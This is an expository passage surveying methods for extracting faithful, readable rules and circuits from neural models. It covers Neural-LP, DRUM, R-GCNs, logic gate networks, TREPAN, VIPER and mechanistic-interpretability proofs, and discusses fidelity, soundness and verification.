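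A faithful program for max-Neural-LP has to include every rule whose confidence exceeds the prediction threshold, and the best threshold was typically around 0.00001. The smallest FB15K-237 set has 180 relations, which allows 180³, or about 5.8 million, chains of three relations for each conclusion. Even if only a tiny fraction of them exceed the threshold, the program may be too long for anyone to read.

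For DRUM, Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach: they kept the counting and extended the language of the rules. One of their examples is a model that predicts a flu diagnosis for anybody who has been in contact with at least two flu patients. Written for flu alone, the rule that describes it exactly is:

```
has_flu(X) ← met(X,Y), has_flu(Y),
             met(X,Z), has_flu(Z), Y ≠ Z
```

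Plain Datalog cannot express the last condition, that Y and Z are different people. Wang and colleagues proved that rules of this kind, which they call multipath rules, can reproduce any DRUM model. The number of copies of each chain is limited because, after enough matches, a chain clears the threshold alone and further matches don't change the result.

But the limit can be high. If a chain of two conditions has a weight of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, it takes 51 matches to exceed the threshold. The corresponding rule has 102 ordinary conditions and 1,275 inequalities, one for every pair of copies. The extraction procedure must also check every combination of counts across all the chains, which makes it impractical for realistic models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that having so many conditions may make their rules hard to interpret. So an exact description of the model exists, but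 it may be about as hard to read as the model's weights.

It takes less computation to explain only the predictions that the model makes on one fixed dataset. Wang and colleagues' method does this by writing one rule for each predicted fact, and it took less than three minutes on every benchmark. The rules are sound for the model on any data, but they are complete only for that dataset. If someone adds facts, the model may make predictions that none of the rules explain.

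Wang and colleagues also built two restricted versions of DRUM. SMDRUM no longer counts paths but still adds up the evidence from its component models, and extracting its rules remains expensive. MMDRUM adds nothing up, so its rules are plain chains that a computer can list quickly. It cannot express the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there, because this takes two separate links between the same person and the same country. Some of the F1 scores show what the restrictions cost:

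| Benchmark set | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237, third set | 54.3 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995, first set | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| WN18RR, second set | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WN18RR, third set | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

On FB15K-237 and the other three NELL-995 sets, the three versions scored within about two points of each other. On WN18RR, MMDRUM lost between 6 and 14 points. On the family data, the simplest version did best, and Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the extra rules SMDRUM learned there reflect overfitting. One of these adds two conditions about other siblings to the correct rule that a sister's sister is a sister. The performance lost in exchange for a faithful description therefore varies greatly between datasets, and people will probably have to train both versions to measure it.

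### Networks with no sound rules

Relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs) are a popular design for the same task, but they lack the chains of relations that structure Neural-LP and DRUM. Each entity has a list of numbers, and every layer of the network updates the list by adding weighted sums of the neighbours' lists, with different weights for each relation. Because some of the weights are negative, a new neighbour can lower an entity's score and make a prediction disappear. This conflicts with plain Datalog, where a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

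*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* turns this into a way to refute every possible rule for a given output of the network. The method starts with a small set of facts that satisfies the rule's conditions. It attaches a short chain of new entities to the entity in the conclusion, then connects many more entities to the far end of the chain. If the relations and properties of these added entities give them a negative combined influence, adding enough of them outweighs everything else, and the network stops predicting the conclusion even though the rule still derives it.

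The researchers looked for suitable chains by trying 1,000 random combinations for each trained network. They found a suitable chain for every output of every network trained in the ordinary way, so none of those networks had any sound rules. Yet one of them was 99.66% accurate on data in which most of the correct answers followed from the simplest kind of rule, "if R(x,y) then S(x,y)".

This result is easy to overstate, because soundness covers every possible set of facts, and a counterexample may need an entity with far more neighbours than any in the real graph. The network may well follow the simple rule on all the data it will ever receive. The researchers plan to study more relaxed definitions of soundness. An auditor who knows that no entity has more than a hundred neighbours, for example, might accept a guarantee that holds up to that number. But if outsiders can add facts to the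 graph, the extreme cases deserve more attention, because someone could create them on purpose.

An R-GCN can be trained so that it does have sound rules. The strictest way is to set all negative weights to zero after every training step. Milder versions set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs can no longer fall when facts are added. The researchers tested these methods on data they had generated from a mix of rules. Half were plain, and half had exceptions, in the form "if R(x,y) holds and S(y,z) does not, then T(x,y)".

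| Outputs that can never fall | Accuracy | Plain rules used to generate the data that were sound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 89.0% | 0% |
| more than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| more than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| more than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| all (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

Without negative weights, the network lost 22 points of accuracy, and about half of the plain rules were still not sound for it. The lower accuracy is unsurprising, because such a network cannot count the presence of a fact against a conclusion.

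Where the data contained only plain rules, the strictest training barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. On one such dataset, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.5%. It also rose on the three standard benchmarks, in one case from 60.4% to 91.9%, although these benchmarks had few suitable examples for setting the prediction threshold, which may account for part of the difference. Requiring sound rules seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the subject has exceptions. Many policies that people would like to check have exceptions, such as a rule that admits all members except those under suspension.

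### How long the lists are, and whether the rules are true

Even when rules are sound, there can be too many to read. On the FB15K-237 benchmark, the network without negative weights had 13,640 sound rules with a single condition each. Reading them all at five seconds per rule would take about 19 hours. On a WordNet dataset, the same kind of network had 31 sound rules with one condition and 3,095 with two. Most of the two-condition rules are probably redundant, since adding a condition to a sound rule always gives another sound rule. A program could remove these redundant rules, but it could do little to shorten the list of 13,640 single-condition rules.

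Symbolic rule miners avoid the question of faithfulness. AnyBURL, for example, searches the graph for Datalog rules and applies them directly to predict new facts, so there is no separate neural model for the rules to misdescribe. The rules may still be false, and real knowledge graphs don't come with a list of correct rules to check them against.

Cornelio and Thost (2019), in *RuDaS*, avoided this problem by inventing the rules first and generating the facts from them. They then removed some of the facts, added some false ones, and compared what the learned rules derived with what the true rules derive. Averaged over 120 datasets, the F1 scores were 0.30 for AMIE+ (a symbolic miner), 0.22 for FOIL (a symbolic learner from 1990) and 0.16 for Neural-LP. Neural-LP's accuracy was 98.5%, but this means very little, because nearly all possible facts are false and any short list of rules will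 leave most of them out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural-LP. The datasets were small, with roughly 50 to 1,000 facts, and the invented rules could take forms other than chains. Cornelio and Thost also had to cut off its printed rules at a threshold, which discards weak evidence that the model adds up. The low score therefore applies to the printed rules, and the model may have predicted better, but that doesn't help someone who has only the rules.

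Cornelio and Thost also quote a rule from earlier work that shows what readable rules are good for:

```
gender(X,male) ← isCEO(X,Y), isCompany(Y)
```

The rule may fit many existing graphs, but anyone who reads it can see that it is biased and should not be used to fill in missing facts. Nobody would notice it in a table of weights. But a reader can object only to listed rules, and a model that adds up evidence could spread the same bias over a dozen rules, each too weak to reach the threshold for printing.

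## Turning soft logic into crisp rules and circuits

Discretization, the step that makes weighted rules crisp, can change a system's answers even when every weight is easy to read. Suppose a model raises a fire alarm when the weights of all the rules that match a room add up to more than 0.8, and it has learned two rules:

```
0.5   alarm(R) ← smoke(R)
0.5   alarm(R) ← heat(R)
```

If an engineer keeps only rules with weights above 0.5, both rules are dropped and the alarm never sounds. Lowering the cut-off enough to keep them makes the alarm sound whenever somebody burns toast.

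| The room has | Soft model | Neither rule kept | Both rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke only | no | no | alarm |
| heat only | no | no | alarm |
| smoke and heat | alarm | no | alarm |

As with Neural-LP's weak chains, the crisp rule that matches the model combines the conditions, so rounding each rule separately cannot produce it. If the model had twenty such rules, an exact crisp version would need 190 combined rules, one for each pair.

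The discretization gap is the difference in behaviour or accuracy between the soft model and its crisp version. How much it matters depends on which version people run. Neural-LP keeps using its weights after the rules are printed, so a gap means the rules misdescribe the running system. If people discard the soft model and run the crisp rules, the gap reduces accuracy, but the rules they read and check are the ones in use. The alarm program that never sounds, for example, is useless, but its rules still accurately describe what it does.

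### Choosing the rules after training

*Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* describes DFOL, a learner that represents each rule as a row of weights, one per candidate condition. After training, DFOL tries 21 cut-offs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and each time keeps the conditions whose weights exceed the cut-off. A row with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 yields three different rules, with one, two and three conditions. DFOL then calculates how often each rule's conclusion holds in the known facts when its conditions do, and drops the rules that fall below a chosen minimum.

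This filter checks each rule against the known facts. On small tasks, *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* sets the threshold to 1, so no surviving rule has a counterexample among those facts. The paper's method, DFOL, solved 20 of 22 such tasks and ran out of memory on the other two. Correct rules can look wrong when a knowledge base has missing facts, so there the threshold is only 0.3. A rule can then survive even if the known facts fail to support its conclusion in seven cases out of ten. Neither setting tests whether the rules match the trained weights, but DFOL doesn't need that test because it makes its predictions with the extracted program.

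*GLIDR* uses a method called top-p. Each slot in a rule has a probability for every predicate that might fill it. Top-p takes the likeliest predicates until they account for a chosen share p of the probability, and joins them with "or" if there are several. With p set to 0.25, it produced this rule:

```
niece(X,Y) ← niece(X,Z), (aunt(Y,X) or uncle(Y,X)), brother(Y,Z)
```

The last condition requires Y to be somebody's brother, so the rule can never apply to an aunt, even though "aunt" appears in it. The researchers interpret the rule as a compromise between one for uncles and one for aunts.

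Extraction cost GLIDR a good deal of accuracy. This is how often it ranked the right answer first:

| Dataset | Soft model | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Kinships | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| UMLS (medical terms) | 87.8% | 71.2% |

On Kinships and UMLS, the extracted rules still did better than the soft versions of the other rule learners compared. But GLIDR still ranked answers by a weighted sum of scores from the eight rules it learned for each predicate, so the right-hand column doesn't measure the crisp rules alone. Its inference can also accept a case wrongly when a rule's conditions form a loop, even if no choice of constants satisfies all the conditions at once. A standard logic solver given the same printed rules could therefore answer differently.

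Top-p does not guarantee agreement. When training has nearly settled on one predicate per slot, it usually gives the same rule as taking the most likely predicate. Otherwise, the choice of method matters, and since none was best for every rule, the researchers suggest searching over possible extractions instead.

### Networks built from sixteen gates

Researchers have studied the gap most closely in differentiable logic gate networks. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues designed these networks for speed in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). A logic gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. The inputs can form four pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR (which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1), and trivial gates that copy an input or always return 0.

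The network consists of layers of nodes. Before training, a random procedure picks two nodes in the previous layer as the inputs of each node, and this wiring never changes. Training only chooses the gates. To make the choice gradual, Petersen and colleagues replace each gate with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1:

```
A and B:   A × B
A or B:    A + B − A × B
A xor B:   A + B − 2 × A × B
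```

Each node has 16 weights, which softmax turns into probabilities, and its output is the average of the 16 formulas weighted by those probabilities. After training, each node keeps only its most probable gate. To classify a digit, the network might have 1,000 output nodes, 100 for each digit from 0 to 9, and it predicts the digit whose nodes output the most 1s.

A soft node with probability 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR returns 0.4 when its inputs are 1 and 0. After rounding, it is an AND gate and returns 0. If all 100 output nodes for a digit were like this, rounding would lower the digit's score from 40 to 0. The soft formulas also assume that a gate's inputs are independent. If both inputs of an XOR gate are copies of one earlier node with the value 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, although the XOR of a bit with itself is always 0.

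On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues found that most nodes settled on one gate and that rounding changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. The rounded circuits classified over a million images per second on a single processor core, with more than 97.5% accuracy. The largest network they trained on any task had about 5 million gates.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) adapted the earlier design to images by applying the same small circuits across the whole picture. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), a related design called the differentiable logic network also learns the wiring and the thresholds that turn continuous measurements into bits.

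### A larger gap on photographs

The gap is more noticeable on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained networks with 12 layers of 256,000 nodes each, or about 3.07 million gates in total. Rounding reduced accuracy by about 3%, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. Almost half of the nodes (49.81%) were barely closer to selecting a single gate than untrained nodes, especially in the early layers. Unfinished training may partly explain this, since the runs stopped after 48 hours while the network was still improving.

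Yousefi and colleagues measure the gap as the difference in accuracy between the soft and crisp versions, which can hide disagreements. If each version misclassifies 100 of 10,000 images and no image is in both sets, the gap is zero, but the versions give different answers on 200 images. A small gap therefore doesn't justify applying a proof about the circuit to the soft network.

During training, Yousefi and colleagues added random noise to each node's 16 weights and ran only the gate whose weight plus noise was highest. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes the probability of choosing each gate exactly equal to its softmax probability. A hard choice gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they used a straight-through gradient. They ran the chosen gate forwards, then computed the corrections as if the node had returned the soft average.

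Training with noise and a straight-through gradient reduced the gap by 98% and left no undecided nodes. The new networks also matched the ordinary network's best accuracy about 4.5 times faster, and the best of them reached 57.8%. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding the straight-through gradient narrowed it further but slowed training slightly. Yousefi and colleagues also derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the noise favours weights that can change slightly without hurting performance much.

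None of this guarantees that the final circuit will work as well as the network did in training. Each time the network runs in training, it uses a new random selection of crisp gates, while the final circuit uses each node's most likely gate. The evidence that the final circuit works equally well is its measured accuracy.

### What temperature and entropy can guarantee

Another remedy is to lower the temperature, a number that divides the weights before softmax. If two gates have weights 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first gate 99.995%. Annealing means lowering the temperature gradually, which brings the soft network arbitrarily close to the crisp one. But lowering the temperature doesn't change which gate has the highest weight, so doing it after training produces the same circuit as rounding. Annealing can improve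 the circuit only if training continues while the temperature falls, so that the other nodes can adapt.

An entropy penalty increases the loss for every node that spreads its probability over several gates. ANDRE's penalties, which push its weights towards definite choices, serve the same purpose. If the entropy reaches exactly zero and the inputs are bits, the soft and crisp networks are identical. If the entropy is only close to zero, they can still differ.

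Gerlach (2026) proved in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that rounding each node to its most likely gate can cause a large error even when every node is nearly certain. Suppose each of 1,000 nodes has probability 0.99 on the gate that always returns 0 and 0.01 on the gate that always returns 1, and the correct sum of their outputs is 10. The soft outputs add up to exactly 10, but after rounding, every node returns 0, so the sum is 0. A circuit with ten nodes set to 1 would give the correct sum, but choosing each node's most likely gate can't produce it. With a million nodes, each could be 99.999% certain and the error would be just as large. As in the fire alarm example, many small contributions matter only together.

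The counterexample is contrived, and trained networks may not resemble it, so Gerlach also fixed single gates in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the loss changed. A node's entropy predicted this change poorly, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 across layers. Multiplying the change in the node's output by the sensitivity of the loss to that output gave a better predictor, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99. However, this predictor only worked for judging the most likely gate. When Gerlach used it to pick a different gate, it often selected large changes, for which its predictions were unreliable.

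He then compared ways of making the gates crisp during training. These are the accuracies of the final circuits on CIFAR-10, for two sizes of a compact design and for a small network modelled on the convolutional one of 2024:

| When the gates become crisp | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Convolutional design of 2024, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| after training | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| one by one, once a node's entropy settles | 64.1% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
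| one by one, once the predictor expects a lower loss | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| all at once, partway through training | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% |

The crudest schedule did about as well as the most careful one. Doing some of the training with crisp gates seems to matter more than which gates become crisp first. Gerlach also points out that closing the gap between the soft model and the circuit is a limited aim, because a circuit can match its soft model exactly and still be worse than another circuit with the same wiring.

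### What a solver can prove about a circuit

A finished circuit is a large logical formula, so people can put questions about it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Each gate turns into a few short conditions. For a gate c that computes "a and b", they are:

```
a or not c
b or not c
c or not a or not b
```

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check fairness. The solver takes two copies of the same circuit and searches for two people who match in everything except, say, ethnicity, but get different predictions. If it proves that no such pair exists, the result covers every possible input, including people who appear in no dataset.

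Their property includes a confidence threshold κ:

```
for all x and x′:
if x and x′ are similar and confidence(x) > κ, then prediction(x) = prediction(x′)
```

Confidence is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer. If 90 gates output 1 for one class and 10 do for the other, the confidence is 0.9. Kresse and colleagues tried different confidence thresholds to find the lowest one at which the property holds. They did the same for robustness, where x and x′ may differ slightly in their numerical features.

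The circuits had at most 900 gates, in three layers of 50 to 300 each. They made predictions from five tables of personal data on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. On one of the largest circuits and one of the smallest, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds. With eight hours per search, the solver found fairness thresholds for all circuits on four of the five tables. On the German Credit table, which has the most features, it mostly failed above 100 gates per layer. Circuit size alone therefore doesn't determine how hard the search is. On the income data, enlarging the output layer slowed the solver much more than enlarging the earlier layers.

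These proofs are about the circuit that makes the predictions, so they avoid the trouble with rules extracted from Neural-LP. But they prove less than the word "fairness" suggests. Below the threshold, two people who differ only in ethnicity may still get different predictions. The property also allows a circuit to treat people differently because of some other feature that tends to go with ethnicity. A property can also hold only because it never applies. This happened with robustness to larger changes on the income data, where the solver returned thresholds that no possible input exceeds. Kresse and colleagues discovered this by separately checking whether any input reached the threshold, and anyone who relies on such proofs should do the same.

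They left complex image tasks to future work. The CIFAR-10 circuits of Yousefi and colleagues have over 3,000 times as many gates as the largest circuit in these experiments, and the failures on German Credit suggest that a solver may struggle with circuits far smaller than those.

### Crisp gates that nobody can read

Each gate in these circuits is easier to understand than any rule in this area of machine learning, and a computer can execute every gate exactly, but that doesn't make a large circuit readable. Because the wiring is random, a gate in the first layer might compute the XOR of two bits from unrelated parts of a photograph. There is no name for what that gate computes, and the gates that use its output are no easier to name. After 12 layers, one output can depend on as many as 2¹² = 4,096 input bits.

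In the small circuits, which have three layers, each output depends on at most eight input bits, so its complete behaviour fits in a table of 256 rows. The input bits represent recognisable facts, such as a person's job category or whether their age is above a certain value. A patient auditor could learn something from these tables, though each prediction still depends on a vote among dozens or hundreds of outputs.

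A solver can spare the auditor much of this reading. When a fairness check fails, the solver returns an example of two people who differ only in ethnicity but whom the circuit treats differently. Anyone can understand that example without reading the circuit. This works because both the requirement and the failure can be described using the columns of the table. The inputs of a CIFAR-10 circuit, however, record only how bright a pixel is in one colour. A solver could check whether small changes to the pixels alter the prediction, but not whether the circuit recognises every dog, because nobody could define "dog" in terms of pixels.

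## Simplified rule models of trained neural networks

Most of the systems so far included logic from the start. An older approach leaves the network alone: somebody trains it in the ordinary way and afterwards writes rules that imitate it. By the mid-1990s there were so many ways of doing this that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, drew up a taxonomy, which Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, call the ADT taxonomy after their initials. *Understanding the data*, an online overview, lists several ways in which the methods differ:

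- Expressive power is the type of rule that a method can produce.
- Quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if retraining the network and extracting again gives rules that classify new cases in the same way.
- Translucency is how far a method looks inside the network. Some methods write rules for individual nodes, while others use only the network's answers.

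### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used only the answers. Their algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, which is a set of nested yes-or-no questions. Each route from the top question to a final answer, or leaf, is one if-then rule. TREPAN works as follows:

1. The network labels all the training examples, and its labels replace the true ones.
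2. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every example the same answer.
3. TREPAN picks the leaf where a further question could most improve agreement with the network.
4. It gathers at least 1,000 examples that would end up at this leaf. If the training data contain too few, it makes up more by drawing each feature's value at random, in proportion to how often that value occurs in the data, and the network labels them.
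5. It finds the question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions.
6. The question creates new leaves. A leaf becomes final once TREPAN is statistically confident that the network gives nearly all examples there the same answer. The others go back to step 3.
7. The process stops when every leaf is final or the tree has 15 questions.

The made-up examples in step 4 give TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree learners, which have less and less data towards the bottom of the tree. But TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so some examples may combine values that never occur together.

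The improved questions in step 5 have the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?" They suit networks that add up weak evidence. For example, describing the model with twenty weak alarm rules would take 190 ordinary rules but only one question of this form, "do at least two of these twenty conditions hold?"

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, two of them about DNA. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, directly on the training data.

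| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree, C4.5 | Questions in tree, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

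These trees are small enough to print on one page, though the number of questions slightly understates their size because one TREPAN question can contain several conditions. The heart disease tree has 20.8 conditions in total, compared with 17.5 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility, which they found hard to measure. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on one case in seven.

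### What 98% agreement can hide

Fidelity gives every test input the same weight:

```
fidelity = test inputs on which the rules and the network agree / all test inputs
```

Suppose a network controls a safety valve in a chemical plant, and engineers have 10,000 test readings, of which 500 show high pressure. The network opens the valve for 300 of these, when the tank is also hot. It leaves the valve shut for the other 200, when the tank is cold, and for all 9,500 readings with normal pressure. A tree limited to one question gives this rule:

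```
open_valve(T) ← high_pressure(T)
```

The rule agrees with the network on 9,500 + 300 = 9,800 readings, so its fidelity is 98%. An auditor sees that the rule is exactly what the plant needs and proves in one line that it opens the valve whenever the pressure is high. However, the network leaves the valve shut in 40% of the high-pressure readings. If high pressure were ten times rarer in the test data, fidelity would be 99.8% despite the same fault.

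The engineers could measure fidelity on the high-pressure readings alone, where it is 60%, but they would need to know beforehand which inputs matter and have enough of them.

TREPAN's way of choosing leaves makes this problem worse. In step 3, it ranks each leaf by

```
share of inputs that arrive at the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)
```

The high-pressure leaf scores 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. A leaf that receives half of all inputs and gets 5% of them wrong scores 0.025, so TREPAN would work on it first, even if those errors were harmless. This order is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it leaves rare cases until last, so the tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN gets to them.

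The alternative to sampling is to prove that a rule fits the network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses validity interval analysis, which according to Craven and Shavlik can verify that a rule is consistent with a network. They add that Thrun had no search method for finding concise sets of rules.

### Closer imitation takes larger trees

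Craven and Shavlik made the size limit adjustable because some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show how quickly trees can grow. They extracted trees from a network that plays the video game Pong, using an existing method called DAGGER and their own, called VIPER. The score is points won minus points lost over 21 rounds. These are the smallest trees that reached each score:

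| Score | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER needs six times as many nodes to gain the last point. The node counts include both questions and answers, so a tree with 31 nodes contains 16 rules and a tree with 769 contains 385. The scores measure how well the trees play rather than how often they agree with the network, but the aim of the imitation here was good play.

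*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because people cannot work through a deep tree themselves, even though they can always look up the rule behind one action. Some of the trees' size may come from the method rather than the task, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

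### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection in 2019. An explanation that fully matched the model would make the model unnecessary, because people could run the explanation instead. An explanation that doesn't fully match is wrong about some inputs, as in the valve example. She concluded that people should use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions.

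One reply is that people may need the network to find good rules, even if they can then discard it. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Bastani and colleagues compared ways of training trees on cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Trees extracted from a network reached the maximum reward of 200, while one method that trained trees without a network to imitate reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs. These results are compatible with Rudin's conclusion about which model to run, but they give people a reason to train the black box first.

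Rules that fully match a model may also be hard to read. The exact rules for DRUM could replace the model, but they contain hundreds of inequalities, so replacing it would bring little benefit.

A mismatch between the rules and the network can also be harmless. Complete rules, which cover every prediction the network makes, are enough to prove that it never makes a forbidden one. This holds even if the rules are unsound, meaning that they also allow predictions the network never makes, and such rules can be much simpler than the network. But someone has to prove that the rules are complete, and a fidelity score cannot establish that.

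### VIPER: verify the tree and run it

Bastani and colleagues had already extracted a tree from the network, proved properties of the tree and used it to play in the network's place, as Rudin's argument suggests.

VIPER starts with a trained network and estimates of the reward that would follow each action. In the first round, the network plays several games, and VIPER trains a tree on the network's actions. In later rounds, the latest tree plays, and VIPER records the action the network would have taken in each situation. Having the tree play matters because its mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have reached. After each round, VIPER adds the new examples to the old ones and trains another tree. For Pong, it ran 80 rounds of ten games each and kept the best tree.

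VIPER also samples situations more often when a wrong action would cost more:

```
weight of a situation = expected reward under the network's policy
                        − expected reward after the worst action
```

Bastani and colleagues justify this with an artificial example. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. It can reach the largest prize only by stepping down from a square near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The network walks left and steps down at that square. In a corridor that takes 50 moves to leave, a policy of always going left agrees with the network on 49 moves, or 98%, but earns nothing. A policy of always going right agrees on only one move in 50 but earns over 149 of a possible 150.

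These are the tasks and what they checked:

| Task | Tree size | Performance | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 out of 21 | small changes to the input leave the action unchanged, at five situations |
| Toy Pong against a wall | 31 nodes | 250 out of 250 | the player never loses |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 out of 200 | the pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
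| Cart-pole, staying in place | 3 nodes | 200 out of 200 | the system returns to its target from nearby starting points |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014, against the network's 4,189 | none |

The toy Pong proof shows how the check works. The player loses if a bouncing ball gets past the paddle at the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree and the physics of the game as one formula, then used a solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen could fail to return there within 40 time steps. If it always returns, the same argument applies after each return, so the player never loses.

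The tree had played 50 perfect games, but the solver found a case where it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in this case, though Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it failed in others. Either adding one question to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and in both cases the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The repaired tree didn't need to match the network, because it had replaced the network as the player.

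The guarantees depend on the description of the game. The Atari Pong tree receives seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, so something else has to extract them from the screen. The cart-pole proofs use approximate physics. Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of Pong's physics, so they checked only robustness for that game. Each robustness check of the tree took under three seconds. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to check a comparable network in four of the same situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

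A controller can also earn high reward without having the property being verified. When Bastani and colleagues checked whether the cart-pole system would settle at its target, both the network and the tree extracted from it failed, even though the tree had a perfect score. They had to extract a new tree from a different controller designed for stability.

### Proofs about the network itself

Nobody has a decision tree that could replace a language model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the network and tried to prove something about it directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

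Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found a simple method in the weights. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whichever gets the most. They used this account to write 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given model.

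| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that can be proved shrinks. A proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless, although the actual errors stayed small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network, which would be a serious obstacle for larger models.

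Still, this is a much stricter test of an explanation than fidelity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for judging both accuracy and simplicity, since a better explanation gives a higher guarantee or a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length gave higher guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. However, average accuracy has the same weakness as average agreement. A guarantee of 95.31% allows errors on nearly 790,000 inputs and does not identify them. The method allows other measures, so an auditor could give dangerous inputs more weight if someone can define them.

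Researchers can also turn the network into an ordinary program. Gross and colleagues mention that Michaud and colleagues did this automatically in 2024, for recurrent networks much smaller than these transformers. If such a program is correct, people can run it instead of the network, as with VIPER.

### Circuits in sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and made them easier to interpret by forcing most of their weights to zero during training, which removed most of the connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

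They then set 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Greater accuracy was always possible but required more connections.

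The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors, a kind of prediction that auditors need and cannot get from a fidelity score. The complete model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

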